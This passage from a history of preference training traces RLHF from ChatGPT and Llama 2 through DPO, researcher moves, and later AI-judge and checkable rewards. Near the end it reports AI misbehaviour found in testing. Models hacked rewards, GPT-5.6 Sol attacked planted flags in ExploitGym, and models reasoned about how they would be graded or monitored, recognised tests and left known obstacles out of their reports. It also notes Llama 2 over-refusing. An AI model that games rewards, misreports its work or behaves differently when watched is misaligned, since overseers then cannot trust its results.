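Some of ChatGPT's faults came from its training. The chatbot was wordy partly because labelers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, a bias OpenAI had already found in its 2020 summarizer. False answers were harder to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and training the model to be cautious made it decline questions it could answer. Imitating labelers' example answers could also teach the model to make things up, because the ideal answer depends on what the model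 knows, but the examples reflected what the labelers knew.

*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Patel, 2024) introduces John Schulman as the person who led ChatGPT's creation. ChatGPT's credits begin with Schulman and Barret Zoph, and the next ten names are in alphabetical order by first name, which suggests that the first two were in charge. Only four of the 87 people listed had co-written the 2017, 2019 or 2020 papers: Jan Leike, Long Ouyang, Ryan Lowe and Chelsea Voss. Schulman had not, though he had co-written the InstructGPT paper. The list also includes Jacob Menick, first author of DeepMind's GopherCite paper, so people with experience of the method were moving from DeepMind to OpenAI too.

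OpenAI didn't expect much from ChatGPT. According to *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), the team saw chatbots as a neglected area of machine learning with no successful precedents. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a language model for science, after it generated false research. OpenAI's staff discussed limiting the product to meetings, writing or coding, but Schulman argued for keeping it broad. Some staff wanted to wait for GPT-4.

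ChatGPT's success changed what other companies thought they needed, and Google rushed to release Bard. At Meta, eight of Galactica's nine authors went on to work on Llama 2. The Llama 2 paper said that open models could match GPT-3 but couldn't replace ChatGPT, Bard or Claude, because those products had been heavily fine-tuned on human preferences.

### Meta buys a million comparisons

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) described how Meta trained its chat models, which had up to 70 billion parameters. Many of the researchers had at first preferred to have people write example answers. Reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability and seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers.

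Meta's Llama 2 team began fine-tuning with public collections of instructions and answers, then found that a few thousand higher-quality examples from its own vendors worked better than millions from elsewhere. It stopped after collecting 27,540 examples. When the team compared 180 of the labelers' answers with the model's, the model's were often just as good, so the team shifted its effort to having labelers choose between pairs of model answers.

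Meta collected 1,418,091 of these in 14 weekly batches, nearly nine times as many as Anthropic had used in 2022. The first batch had 5,561 and the last 249,356. A labeler wrote a prompt, saw responses from two versions of the model, picked one and marked how much better it was. Most labs threw that last piece of information away or never asked for it. Meta put it into the reward model's loss as a margin, m:

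loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the Bradley–Terry probability for a score gap of x. If the chosen response scores one point higher than the other, the loss without a margin is 0.31. If the labeler called the response "significantly better" and the margin is 1, the gap counts as zero and the loss rises to 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart.

The researchers tried two sets of margins on the helpfulness comparisons:

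| Labeler's rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy with none | Accuracy with small | Accuracy with large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

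The margin improved results by only half a percentage point. It also pushed scores toward the extremes, and Touvron and colleagues warn that PPO can be sensitive to such a change.

Overall accuracy was only 63% despite the large amount of data, partly because many of the pairs were close in quality. Close pairs became more common as the model improved. GPT-4 got 58.6% of the same helpfulness pairs right.

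### Two reward models and five rounds

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, citing Anthropic's finding that the two goals can conflict. Sparrow also had separate scores, but an attractive answer could outweigh a serious violation. Meta's rule for combining the scores doesn't allow that trade:

- If the prompt carries a safety tag, or the safety score is below 0.15, the reward is the safety score.
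- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

Both scores run from 0 to 1. On test data, 89% of the responses below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses, which is presumably why Meta also tagged risky prompts in advance. The developers admit that their safety training sometimes went too far, and that the model could refuse reasonable requests or add too many warnings to an answer.

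For the first four rounds, Meta used rejection sampling instead of PPO. The 70-billion-parameter model generated several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta trained the large model to imitate it. Meta trained the smaller models on the same selected answers. OpenAI and DeepMind had used a similar method, best-of-N selection, when answering users, but Meta also used the selected answers to train the model.

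The third RLHF version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat got worse at writing rhyming poems. It had been trained only on samples from the second version, so a skill that weakened in one round could not recover in later ones. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training data.

In the fifth round, Meta ran PPO on top of rejection sampling, with a KL penalty. For the largest model, each step took about five and a half minutes, so a run of 200 to 400 steps took roughly 18 to 37 hours. This was little computation compared with pretraining the same model, which used 1.7 million GPU-hours.

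Meta's own reward models rated its Llama chat model above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third round. Because those reward models had been trained on judgments from Meta's labelers, the team also used GPT-4 as a judge. The final version still won more than 60% of the time, though by a smaller margin. Human raters found the two models nearly even. On about 4,000 prompts, which included no coding or reasoning, they preferred Llama's answer 36% of the time, called 31.5% a tie and preferred ChatGPT's about 32.5% of the time. The result also depended on the setup, since Llama's share rose to 44% when the researchers removed the general instructions they had been giving ChatGPT.

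By the end of the project, the developers had changed their minds about reinforcement learning, which they found highly effective for its cost. They argue that a model trained on written examples also learns from the careless ones and can't write better than the best writers.

### What Meta learned from papers

None of Llama 2's 68 authors had co-written the 2017, 2019 or 2020 papers, or the papers on InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistants, GopherCite or Sparrow. But they took the basic reward-model loss from InstructGPT and the PPO setup from OpenAI's 2020 summarization work. They also adapted Anthropic's context distillation into a method called Ghost Attention, which keeps the model following an instruction given at the start of a conversation. The model had dropped its assigned persona by the sixth turn without Ghost Attention, but still kept it at the twentieth when the method was used.

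Meta also used other labs' data. While it waited for its own labels, it trained its reward models on public comparisons, including OpenAI's on summaries and web answers and Anthropic's on helpfulness and harmlessness. It kept using them afterward because they did no harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit. Meta trained its safety reward model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. It also trained a separate reward model on public data alone, to check that its own hadn't diverged from what people wanted. This is much stronger evidence of influence than a citation, because without those releases Meta would have had to do these things differently.

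Thomas Scialom, one of the project's leaders, had published work in 2020 on training a summarizer by using a second model to judge its summaries. The team says its rejection sampling is similar to that method.

Llama 2 is therefore the clearest case of a large company adopting the method from published papers, though someone with experience from another lab may have advised the team without being named on the paper. Meta learned the method from the papers, but using it was still expensive because the company had to pay for 1.4 million comparisons.

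### Dropping the reinforcement learning

Smaller groups had trouble with the reinforcement learning itself. PPO needs four large networks in memory, generates text throughout training, and fails in ways that newcomers find hard to diagnose. In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to do without reinforcement learning. All six were at Stanford University, and none had worked on the earlier papers from OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

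Their method, DPO, starts from a formula that OpenAI's 2019 work had already relied on. Under a KL penalty, the best possible policy is the original model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β). Rafailov and colleagues turned this around and asked what reward would make a given policy the best one:

r = β log(π/ρ) + β log Z

As before, π is the policy's probability for an answer and ρ is the original model's. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry rule uses only the difference between two scores, so Z cancels. If labelers preferred answer A to answer B, the loss becomes

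loss = −log σ(β log(π(A)/ρ(A)) − β log(π(B)/ρ(B)))

This is the ordinary loss for a reward model, with the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores. Training the policy on comparisons therefore replaces both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning step. It requires only the policy and the frozen original.

The loss starts at 0.69 because the policy and the original model are still identical. If training makes A 20 times as likely as it was and B half as likely, then with β at 0.1 the difference inside the brackets is 0.1 × (3.00 + 0.69) = 0.37, and the loss falls to 0.53. Comparisons that the policy still ranks wrongly influence each update most. When the researchers removed this weighting, the model could break down.

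Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the Reddit comparisons that OpenAI had released in 2020. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time. The researchers also used Anthropic's conversations, but the public PPO model they found for these was no better than an untuned one, so that test is weak evidence of how DPO compares with well-trained PPO. None of the models they tested had more than 6 billion parameters.

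DPO isn't strictly RLHF, though it pursues the same objective and needs the same kind of human comparisons. Its drawback is that it learns from a fixed set of comparisons. The Atari agents of 2017 had done badly when they received all their labels at the start of training. The Stanford group also left open how a DPO model fails when it is over-optimized.

Meta adopted DPO within about a year. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a reward model on human comparisons, used it to pick the best of several answers, fine-tuned Llama 3 on those answers, and finished with DPO. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, Meta had also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computation on large models and performed better. Meta dropped the reinforcement learning but still used human comparisons to train both the reward model and Llama 3 itself, although the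 review contrasts Llama 3 with models that use RLHF.

People also wrote less of the data. Their answers made up 2.4% of the examples for languages other than English, while Llama models generated more than 2.7 million examples for programming. Training the largest model on its own code did not help, and sometimes made it worse, until Meta began running the code and keeping only what passed, which meant a test could replace the labeler for this kind of work. About a fifth of the solutions failed at first but passed after the model revised them using the error messages.

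### Mistral, the Chinese labs and xAI

The French company Mistral also used DPO to train the chat version of its Mixtral model. Two of its founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, came from Meta's original Llama team. Touvron and colleagues thank them for helping to get Llama 2 started, though this doesn't show that they worked on its preference training. In China, published methods had clearly reached both Alibaba, whose Qwen team reported using a reward model and PPO in 2023, and DeepSeek, which reported using DPO in early 2024.

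xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a harder case because it has published little about how it trained its chatbot, Grok. On paper, it had more experience to draw on than Meta. Its co-founder Tobias Pohlen had co-written the 2018 Atari paper at DeepMind, and two others, Igor Babuschkin and Kyle Kosic, are in OpenAI's credits for ChatGPT. But one paper from 2018 doesn't show that Pohlen had a hand in Grok's training, and Babuschkin and Kosic appear far down a list that doesn't say what anyone did. Any of them might have set up Grok's training, or none. Without a contribution statement or a first-hand account, the step is undetermined.

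### What the labeling firms could pass on

OpenAI and Anthropic had both found labelers through Upwork, so the same person could have worked for both. Meta used several labeling vendors for Llama 2 but didn't name them.

Meta's experience suggests that data-labeling vendors had expertise they could carry from one lab to another. Touvron and colleagues found that examples from different vendors led to markedly different models. Labelers also got faster as they became familiar with the work, and they kept that skill when a contract ended and a competitor could hire them.

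Meta also had to teach its vendors. It wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and asked labelers to start with simple prompts and move to harder ones over the following weeks. A vendor that did this work would know a good deal about how Meta trained its models. Confidentiality agreements would give the vendor a reason not to say whether it used that knowledge for its next customer.

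### Would someone else have done it?

By the end of 2022, the people who had developed RLHF as a safety technique had helped set off a commercial race. Eight weeks after ChatGPT came out, Christiano (2023) published *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, in which he defended the work he had done at OpenAI.

He had wanted to study harder problems, such as how people can supervise a system whose work they can't judge. But most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had no interest in what might go wrong with it. The proposed solutions to the harder problems, including debate and recursive reward modeling, also relied on training with human judgments, so somebody had to build the basic version first.

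The main objection to RLHF was that it made AI more useful, and so more profitable, and brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano answered that RLHF added little to companies' revenue at the time, because imitation worked nearly as well. He argued that as it came to matter more, other people would have developed it anyway.

A commenter whom Christiano calls Oliver found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver estimated that ChatGPT had been worth about $10 billion in extra AI investment and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Oliver argued that if RLHF had been an obvious next step, some other company should have adopted it in the years after GPT-3, but no capabilities-focused lab had built an RLHF system except Anthropic, which had many of the same people.

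Christiano thought the chat window mattered more than RLHF. ChatGPT was free, anyone could use it, and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. He also thought Schulman's team would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him, because Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Oliver replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialization. Christiano doubted it, because Schulman wanted to make useful things.

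The two sides had one fairly direct comparison, between two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that people rated highest, and trained the later text-davinci-003 with PPO and a reward model. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, and several users agreed that the bigger jump was from the original GPT-3 to 002. The models were easy to confuse, and *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* includes an apology for helping spread the belief that 002 was trained with RLHF.

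This comparison supports Christiano less than it appears to. Text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings of a model's outputs, so the comparison doesn't show what a company would have had without any work on human feedback. Meta's first four rounds used a similar method, with a reward model choosing the outputs. Together, the two cases suggest that the human judgments mattered more than PPO did.

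Oliver later cited Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a product that was commercially unviable because it had apparently been trained without RLHF. Oliver was relying on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. One commenter blamed poor data instead, noting that Sydney repeated itself in a way that 002 and LaMDA, also trained without RLHF, did not. As a reasonable compromise, another commenter suggested that RLHF may do little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely based on the bad ones.

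The two came closer on the numbers. Oliver put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2% to 5% to that. Christiano guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence by one to four weeks, while Oliver guessed 8 to 16 weeks. In a footnote added later, Christiano estimated that all his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Nobody can test these guesses, and most of the gap between them comes from how much each thinks ChatGPT mattered.

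The history of the method supports part of each argument. The Darmstadt group trained a summarizer on a learned human reward in 2019 without drawing on the 2017 paper, so it's hard to believe the idea would have gone undiscovered. But Oliver was nearly right about the other labs. The exception was DeepMind, which trained Sparrow and had co-written the 2017 paper. No large company without a link to that paper is known to have trained a general assistant this way until ChatGPT had shown that it was worthwhile. Llama 2 came afterward, and its developers had the originators' papers and data to work from, so we can't tell from it what Meta would have done without them.

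Christiano thought a different criticism was stronger, and conceded that safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to build RLHF and worked in the meantime on things that small models could do. He had wanted RLHF early so that researchers could move on to debate and similar methods, but these mostly didn't work on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected interesting results from much smaller models and was wrong about the size by a factor of about 100.

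## 2024 to 2026: the authors' later moves, and preference training in current models

Christiano had already left OpenAI when he defended RLHF in early 2023, and several of his former colleagues there have since changed employers. The leading labs were all using the method by 2024, so none needed to hire anyone to learn it. These later moves can still be used to check whether a lab's research starts to resemble a new arrival's earlier work.

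### Where the authors went

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He and Ilya Sutskever had led its Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. On May 28, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic (Bloomberg, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic*, 2024).

John Schulman, who had led the work on ChatGPT, made the same move that August but left after about six months. He then joined Thinking Machines Lab, the startup founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup after brief stint*). A March 2026 directory entry, The Official Board's *John Schulman*, lists him as the lab's chief scientist.

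Some people returned to OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes several key employees leaving Thinking Machines for OpenAI within a week in January 2026. One was Barret Zoph, who is listed second in ChatGPT's credits, after Schulman.

Sparrow's two technical leads, Amelia Glaese and Nat McAleese, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano joined government institutes that test AI models but don't build them.

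| Person | Earlier work | Later moves | Latest dated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | 2017 paper, InstructGPT | OpenAI to Anthropic, May 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 |
| John Schulman | InstructGPT, ChatGPT | OpenAI to Anthropic, August 2024; to Thinking Machines, February 2025 | Thinking Machines, March 2026 |
| Amelia Glaese | Sparrow, Gemini | Google DeepMind to OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, December 2024 |
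| Nat McAleese | GopherCite, Sparrow | DeepMind to OpenAI, by June 2024 | OpenAI, June 2024 |
| Jonathan Uesato | Sparrow | To Anthropic, by 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
| Daniel Ziegler | 2019 and 2020 papers | To Anthropic, by 2025 | Anthropic, March 2025 |
| Jeffrey Wu | 2019 and 2020 papers, InstructGPT | Unclear | OpenAI, June 2024 |
| Nisan Stiennon | 2019 and 2020 papers | Unclear | Unclear |
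| Geoffrey Irving | 2019 paper, Sparrow | DeepMind to the UK's AI Security Institute, 2024 | Same institute, 2025 |
| Paul Christiano | 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers, InstructGPT | Alignment Research Center to the US AI Safety Institute, April 2024 | Same institute, April 2024 |

Most of these dates come from papers or announcements, which show only where someone worked at the time. Schulman's entry is the only one from 2026, so anyone else listed may have moved again.

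SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported on moves and retention among AI lab staff in general in its 2025 State of Talent report, using its own database of professional profiles. Engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and about 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. Anthropic had kept about 80% of its hires after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The departure ratios partly reflect which company is hiring fastest, and they don't show what anyone worked on.

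Meta had learned RLHF from papers, but by 2025 it was hiring people with experience in it. In July 2025 it made Shengjia Zhao, one of the first 12 people listed in ChatGPT's credits, chief scientist of its new Superintelligence Labs.

### Leike's agenda at Anthropic

Leike announced that his new team would "continue the superalignment mission" and work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research (Fortune, 2024). Scalable oversight, the aim of his 2018 plan at DeepMind, means helping people supervise work they can't judge unaided. Automated alignment research means getting AI systems to do the research.

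Weak-to-strong generalization was newer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, including Leike and Wu, had introduced it at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). People may one day have to train models that know more than they do, so the researchers set up a version of the problem that they could test. A small model labeled the data, a much larger one trained on those labels, and the team measured how far the larger model rose above its teacher:

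share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. On the comparisons OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models, the student recovered only about 10% of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling. For example, if the teacher picked the preferred answer 60% of the time and the ceiling was 75%, the student would reach 61.5%. The student did considerably better on standard language tests, so a weak teacher held it back most on the data that RLHF depends on.

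This topic appeared on Anthropic's agenda when Leike joined, which is fairly good evidence that he brought it. The evidence that he brought scalable oversight is much weaker. Data Phoenix reported that Anthropic researchers already working on it would now report to Leike, and Leike to Jared Kaplan. Dario Amodei had also helped develop debate at OpenAI, years before he and Leike worked at the same company. Leike later said his team also works on robustness to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. He hadn't mentioned that in his announcement, so his research changed after the move too.

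### Critics and written rules at OpenAI

After his move, McAleese worked with Leike on a project before Leike left. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) lists McAleese as first author and Leike as last, and also includes Maja Trebacz, a lead author of GopherCite. GopherCite quoted its sources so that a labeler could check an answer quickly. The new project tried to make computer code quicker to check by training a second model to point out mistakes.

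To give the researchers known mistakes, labelers inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had found it in a review. Labelers then compared critiques, and OpenAI used the comparisons to train a critic with a reward model and PPO. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred the critic's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labelers had rated flawless. But it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, and a person working with the critic made fewer false reports than the critic alone.

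This is close to the helper agents in Leike's 2018 plan, and it also fits McAleese and Trebacz's earlier work. But OpenAI had already trained models to criticize summaries in 2022, so the two newcomers from DeepMind joined a line of research that Leike had established at OpenAI.

Glaese, similarly, is the last author of *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), which describes how OpenAI taught its reasoning models to follow safety policies. A model first answered risky prompts with the relevant policy included in the prompt, and wrote out its reasoning. A judge model, which also had the policy, selected the good answers. OpenAI then trained the model on those answers with the policy removed from the prompt, and used the judge's scores as a reward in reinforcement learning.

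Sparrow's rule model had also taken the text of a rule as input, but it had learned from labelers what counted as a violation. OpenAI's judge worked directly from the policy. Anthropic had published the other two main ingredients by the end of 2022, in its work on context distillation and Constitutional AI. OpenAI's design does resemble Sparrow's, but OpenAI could have arrived at it without Glaese.

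### Renting the pipeline

Schulman was at Thinking Machines from the beginning, and the company's first product, a fine-tuning service called Tinker, was close to his earlier work. A daily.dev summary of an interview with Schulman describes it as a tool for researchers who want to run post-training algorithms without managing the computers. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* lists researchers at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley among its users. The company's public example code includes supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning against that model, the sequence InstructGPT made standard.

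Tinker customers start from working code, so they don't have to work out the implementation details that Huang and colleagues listed. They still have to supply the comparisons, which were the expensive part for Meta.

### AI judges and answers a program can check

Labelers are no longer the only source of rewards. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares the answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI gives that model a written principle, such as choosing the less harmful response, and asks which of two responses fits it better. The judge's answer is a probability, which the reward model can use as its label. If the judge gives A an 80% chance of being better, the loss is

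−0.8 ln P − 0.2 ln(1 − P)

where P is the reward model's own probability for A. This is lowest when P is also 0.8, and under the Bradley–Terry rule that means a score gap of about 1.4. A doubtful judge therefore produces a small gap, while a single labeler's vote always pushes the scores further apart. In the 2022 experiments, Anthropic used AI feedback only for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness.

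The other new source of reward is a program that can compare a math answer with the known solution, run code against tests or check a formal proof. The reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, including Nathan Lambert, named this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in 2024. It became the main way to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

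These rewards also changed the algorithm. PPO needs a value network, and Schulman talks in the interview about why value functions have become unpopular. DeepSeek's alternative, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the policy answer the same question several times and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

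Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, describes how the company combined the two kinds of reward. For math and code, DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model because it expected the policy to exploit one. It added preference rewards for general requests only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. Using them for longer led to reward hacking, which OpenAI had also encountered with its summarizers in 2020.

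A program that checks only the final answer can miss faulty reasoning. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), by Uesato, Kushman, Irving and colleagues at DeepMind, compared rewarding only the final answer with giving feedback on every step. Rewarding only the final answer produced about as many correct answers and needed fewer labels. But more of those correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, unless the researchers also used feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it.

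### What the labs disclose

The labs now describe all this in a few sentences. The table shows what they have disclosed about each source of reward.

| Lab and model | Human comparisons | AI feedback | Written principles | Checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Not specified | Not specified | Model Spec | Not specified |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 (2025) | Yes | Yes | Constitution | Implied |
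| Google, Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro (2025) | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | Source of comparisons not specified | For filtering data | Not specified | Not specified |
| xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes |

OpenAI's descriptions of its training have become vaguer. In the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI listed data that "users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", and it used the same phrase for GPT-5.6. It dropped the phrase from the training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where it explains that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason, but not where the rewards come from. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI describes using a large set of examples to teach the model its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It also credits some of the model's better behavior to changes in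 "our grading during reinforcement learning", without identifying the grader.

People are still involved in the process. The European Union requires a separate account of training data, and in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports using data from vendors and experienced professionals, as well as conversations from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. The summary also covers later releases of the model, which presumably include GPT-6.2 Astra. The EU's form covers what the data is and where it came from, but not how the developer used it, so a labeler's rankings and written answers would be reported together.

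Anthropic describes the data for Claude Fable 5, from 2026, as a mix of public information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. In its card for Claude 4, a year earlier, Anthropic was more specific about method, naming human feedback, Constitutional AI and training in selected character traits. It also said crowd workers helped with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It only implies that Claude 4 was trained with checkable rewards, by discussing models that write code to pass particular tests without solving the problem. The card for Claude Opus 5, released after Fable 5, still has a section on crowd workers.

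Google is the most explicit about using human comparisons. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists "human-preference data" alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement learning data. The earlier *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* also lists human preferences, along with data on problem-solving and theorem-proving. For Gemini 2.5, Google also reported using more computing for reinforcement learning, with rewards from both checkable answers and a generative model's judgments. It gave no quantities for any of these, so it is unclear how much of the training still depends on people.

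In April 2025, Meta described three post-training steps for Llama 4: light supervised fine-tuning, online reinforcement learning and light DPO. Meta used Llama models to identify training examples that were too easy, then removed them. xAI had published almost nothing about how it trained the first versions of Grok, but one sentence in its Grok 4 model card mentions human feedback, verifiable rewards and grading by a model. The card doesn't identify who brought these methods to xAI.

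### Old faults, new graders

The problems of 2017 to 2022 have followed the method to its new graders. HealthBench, a set of medical questions, scores answers against lists of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to satisfy them. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. On the professional version, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score dropped from 68.2 to

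68.2 − 1.47 × (1,185 / 500) = 64.7

The correction for length in OpenAI's 2020 summarization study was similar in size. HealthBench is a test, but a developer who used its criteria as a reward without correcting for length would train the model to write longer answers.

Agents can exploit checkable rewards too, as one did in the boat race. In ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, an agent has to extract a hidden string called a flag. A program can check whether the flag is correct, but not whether the agent got it legitimately. For some of the hardest tasks, OpenAI planted a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, where the agent was not supposed to look. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting and without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the planted flags 55.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never mounted such an attack, and solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately.

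OpenAI had penalized cheating on other tasks during training but hadn't trained the model on planted flags, so some of what it learned seems to have carried over. The test covers only two planted services, and a model may behave better when it suspects a test. OpenAI also looks for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, but can measure this only when the model writes the reasoning down.

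The next release was worse in some ways. Mowshowitz (2026), summarizing OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests. A grader that gives higher scores to reports of finished work would encourage the omissions, much as labelers encouraged the fake grasp in 2017, but readers outside OpenAI can't check whether this happened without knowing what the grader rewards.

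OpenAI has automated some of the labelers' other work. DeepMind paid people to make Sparrow break its rules, whereas OpenAI now trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI tests the models partly with attackers whose prompts it didn't use in training, and it still employs human red-teamers.

### Less to read

The training section for GPT-6 Astra includes none of the figures that OpenAI gave for InstructGPT in 2022, such as the number of prompts and the size of the reward model. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the center also changed some of its questions. The center's form, reproduced in its *Google Transparency Report*, gives RLHF as an example of data that comes from both models and people, and a developer can tick both boxes without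 revealing anything about its preference comparisons.

A new lab can still learn the basic method from the papers of 2017 to 2023, and much of what came later from DeepSeek's papers. But the leading American labs' documents don't show how those labs now divide the work between labelers, AI judges and programs. To find out, a new lab has to experiment, hire someone who knows or ask a vendor.

Outsiders also have a harder time, and the remaining evidence is lopsided. Reporters cover a well-known researcher's change of job within hours. But the citations and odd design choices that could show a lab learned from a paper are disappearing, because labs no longer publish the details that would contain them. A historian working from the record of 2026 would find many job changes but little about methods, and could easily conclude that ideas spread only when researchers changed jobs.

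Developers can also pass on the effects of preference training through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The new model gets some of the results of the other model's preference training without its comparisons or reward model. OpenAI made synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so some of what labelers taught those models has probably carried over. It also used unnamed third-party models for some of the synthetic data. Mowshowitz reports that by November OpenAI had strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation.
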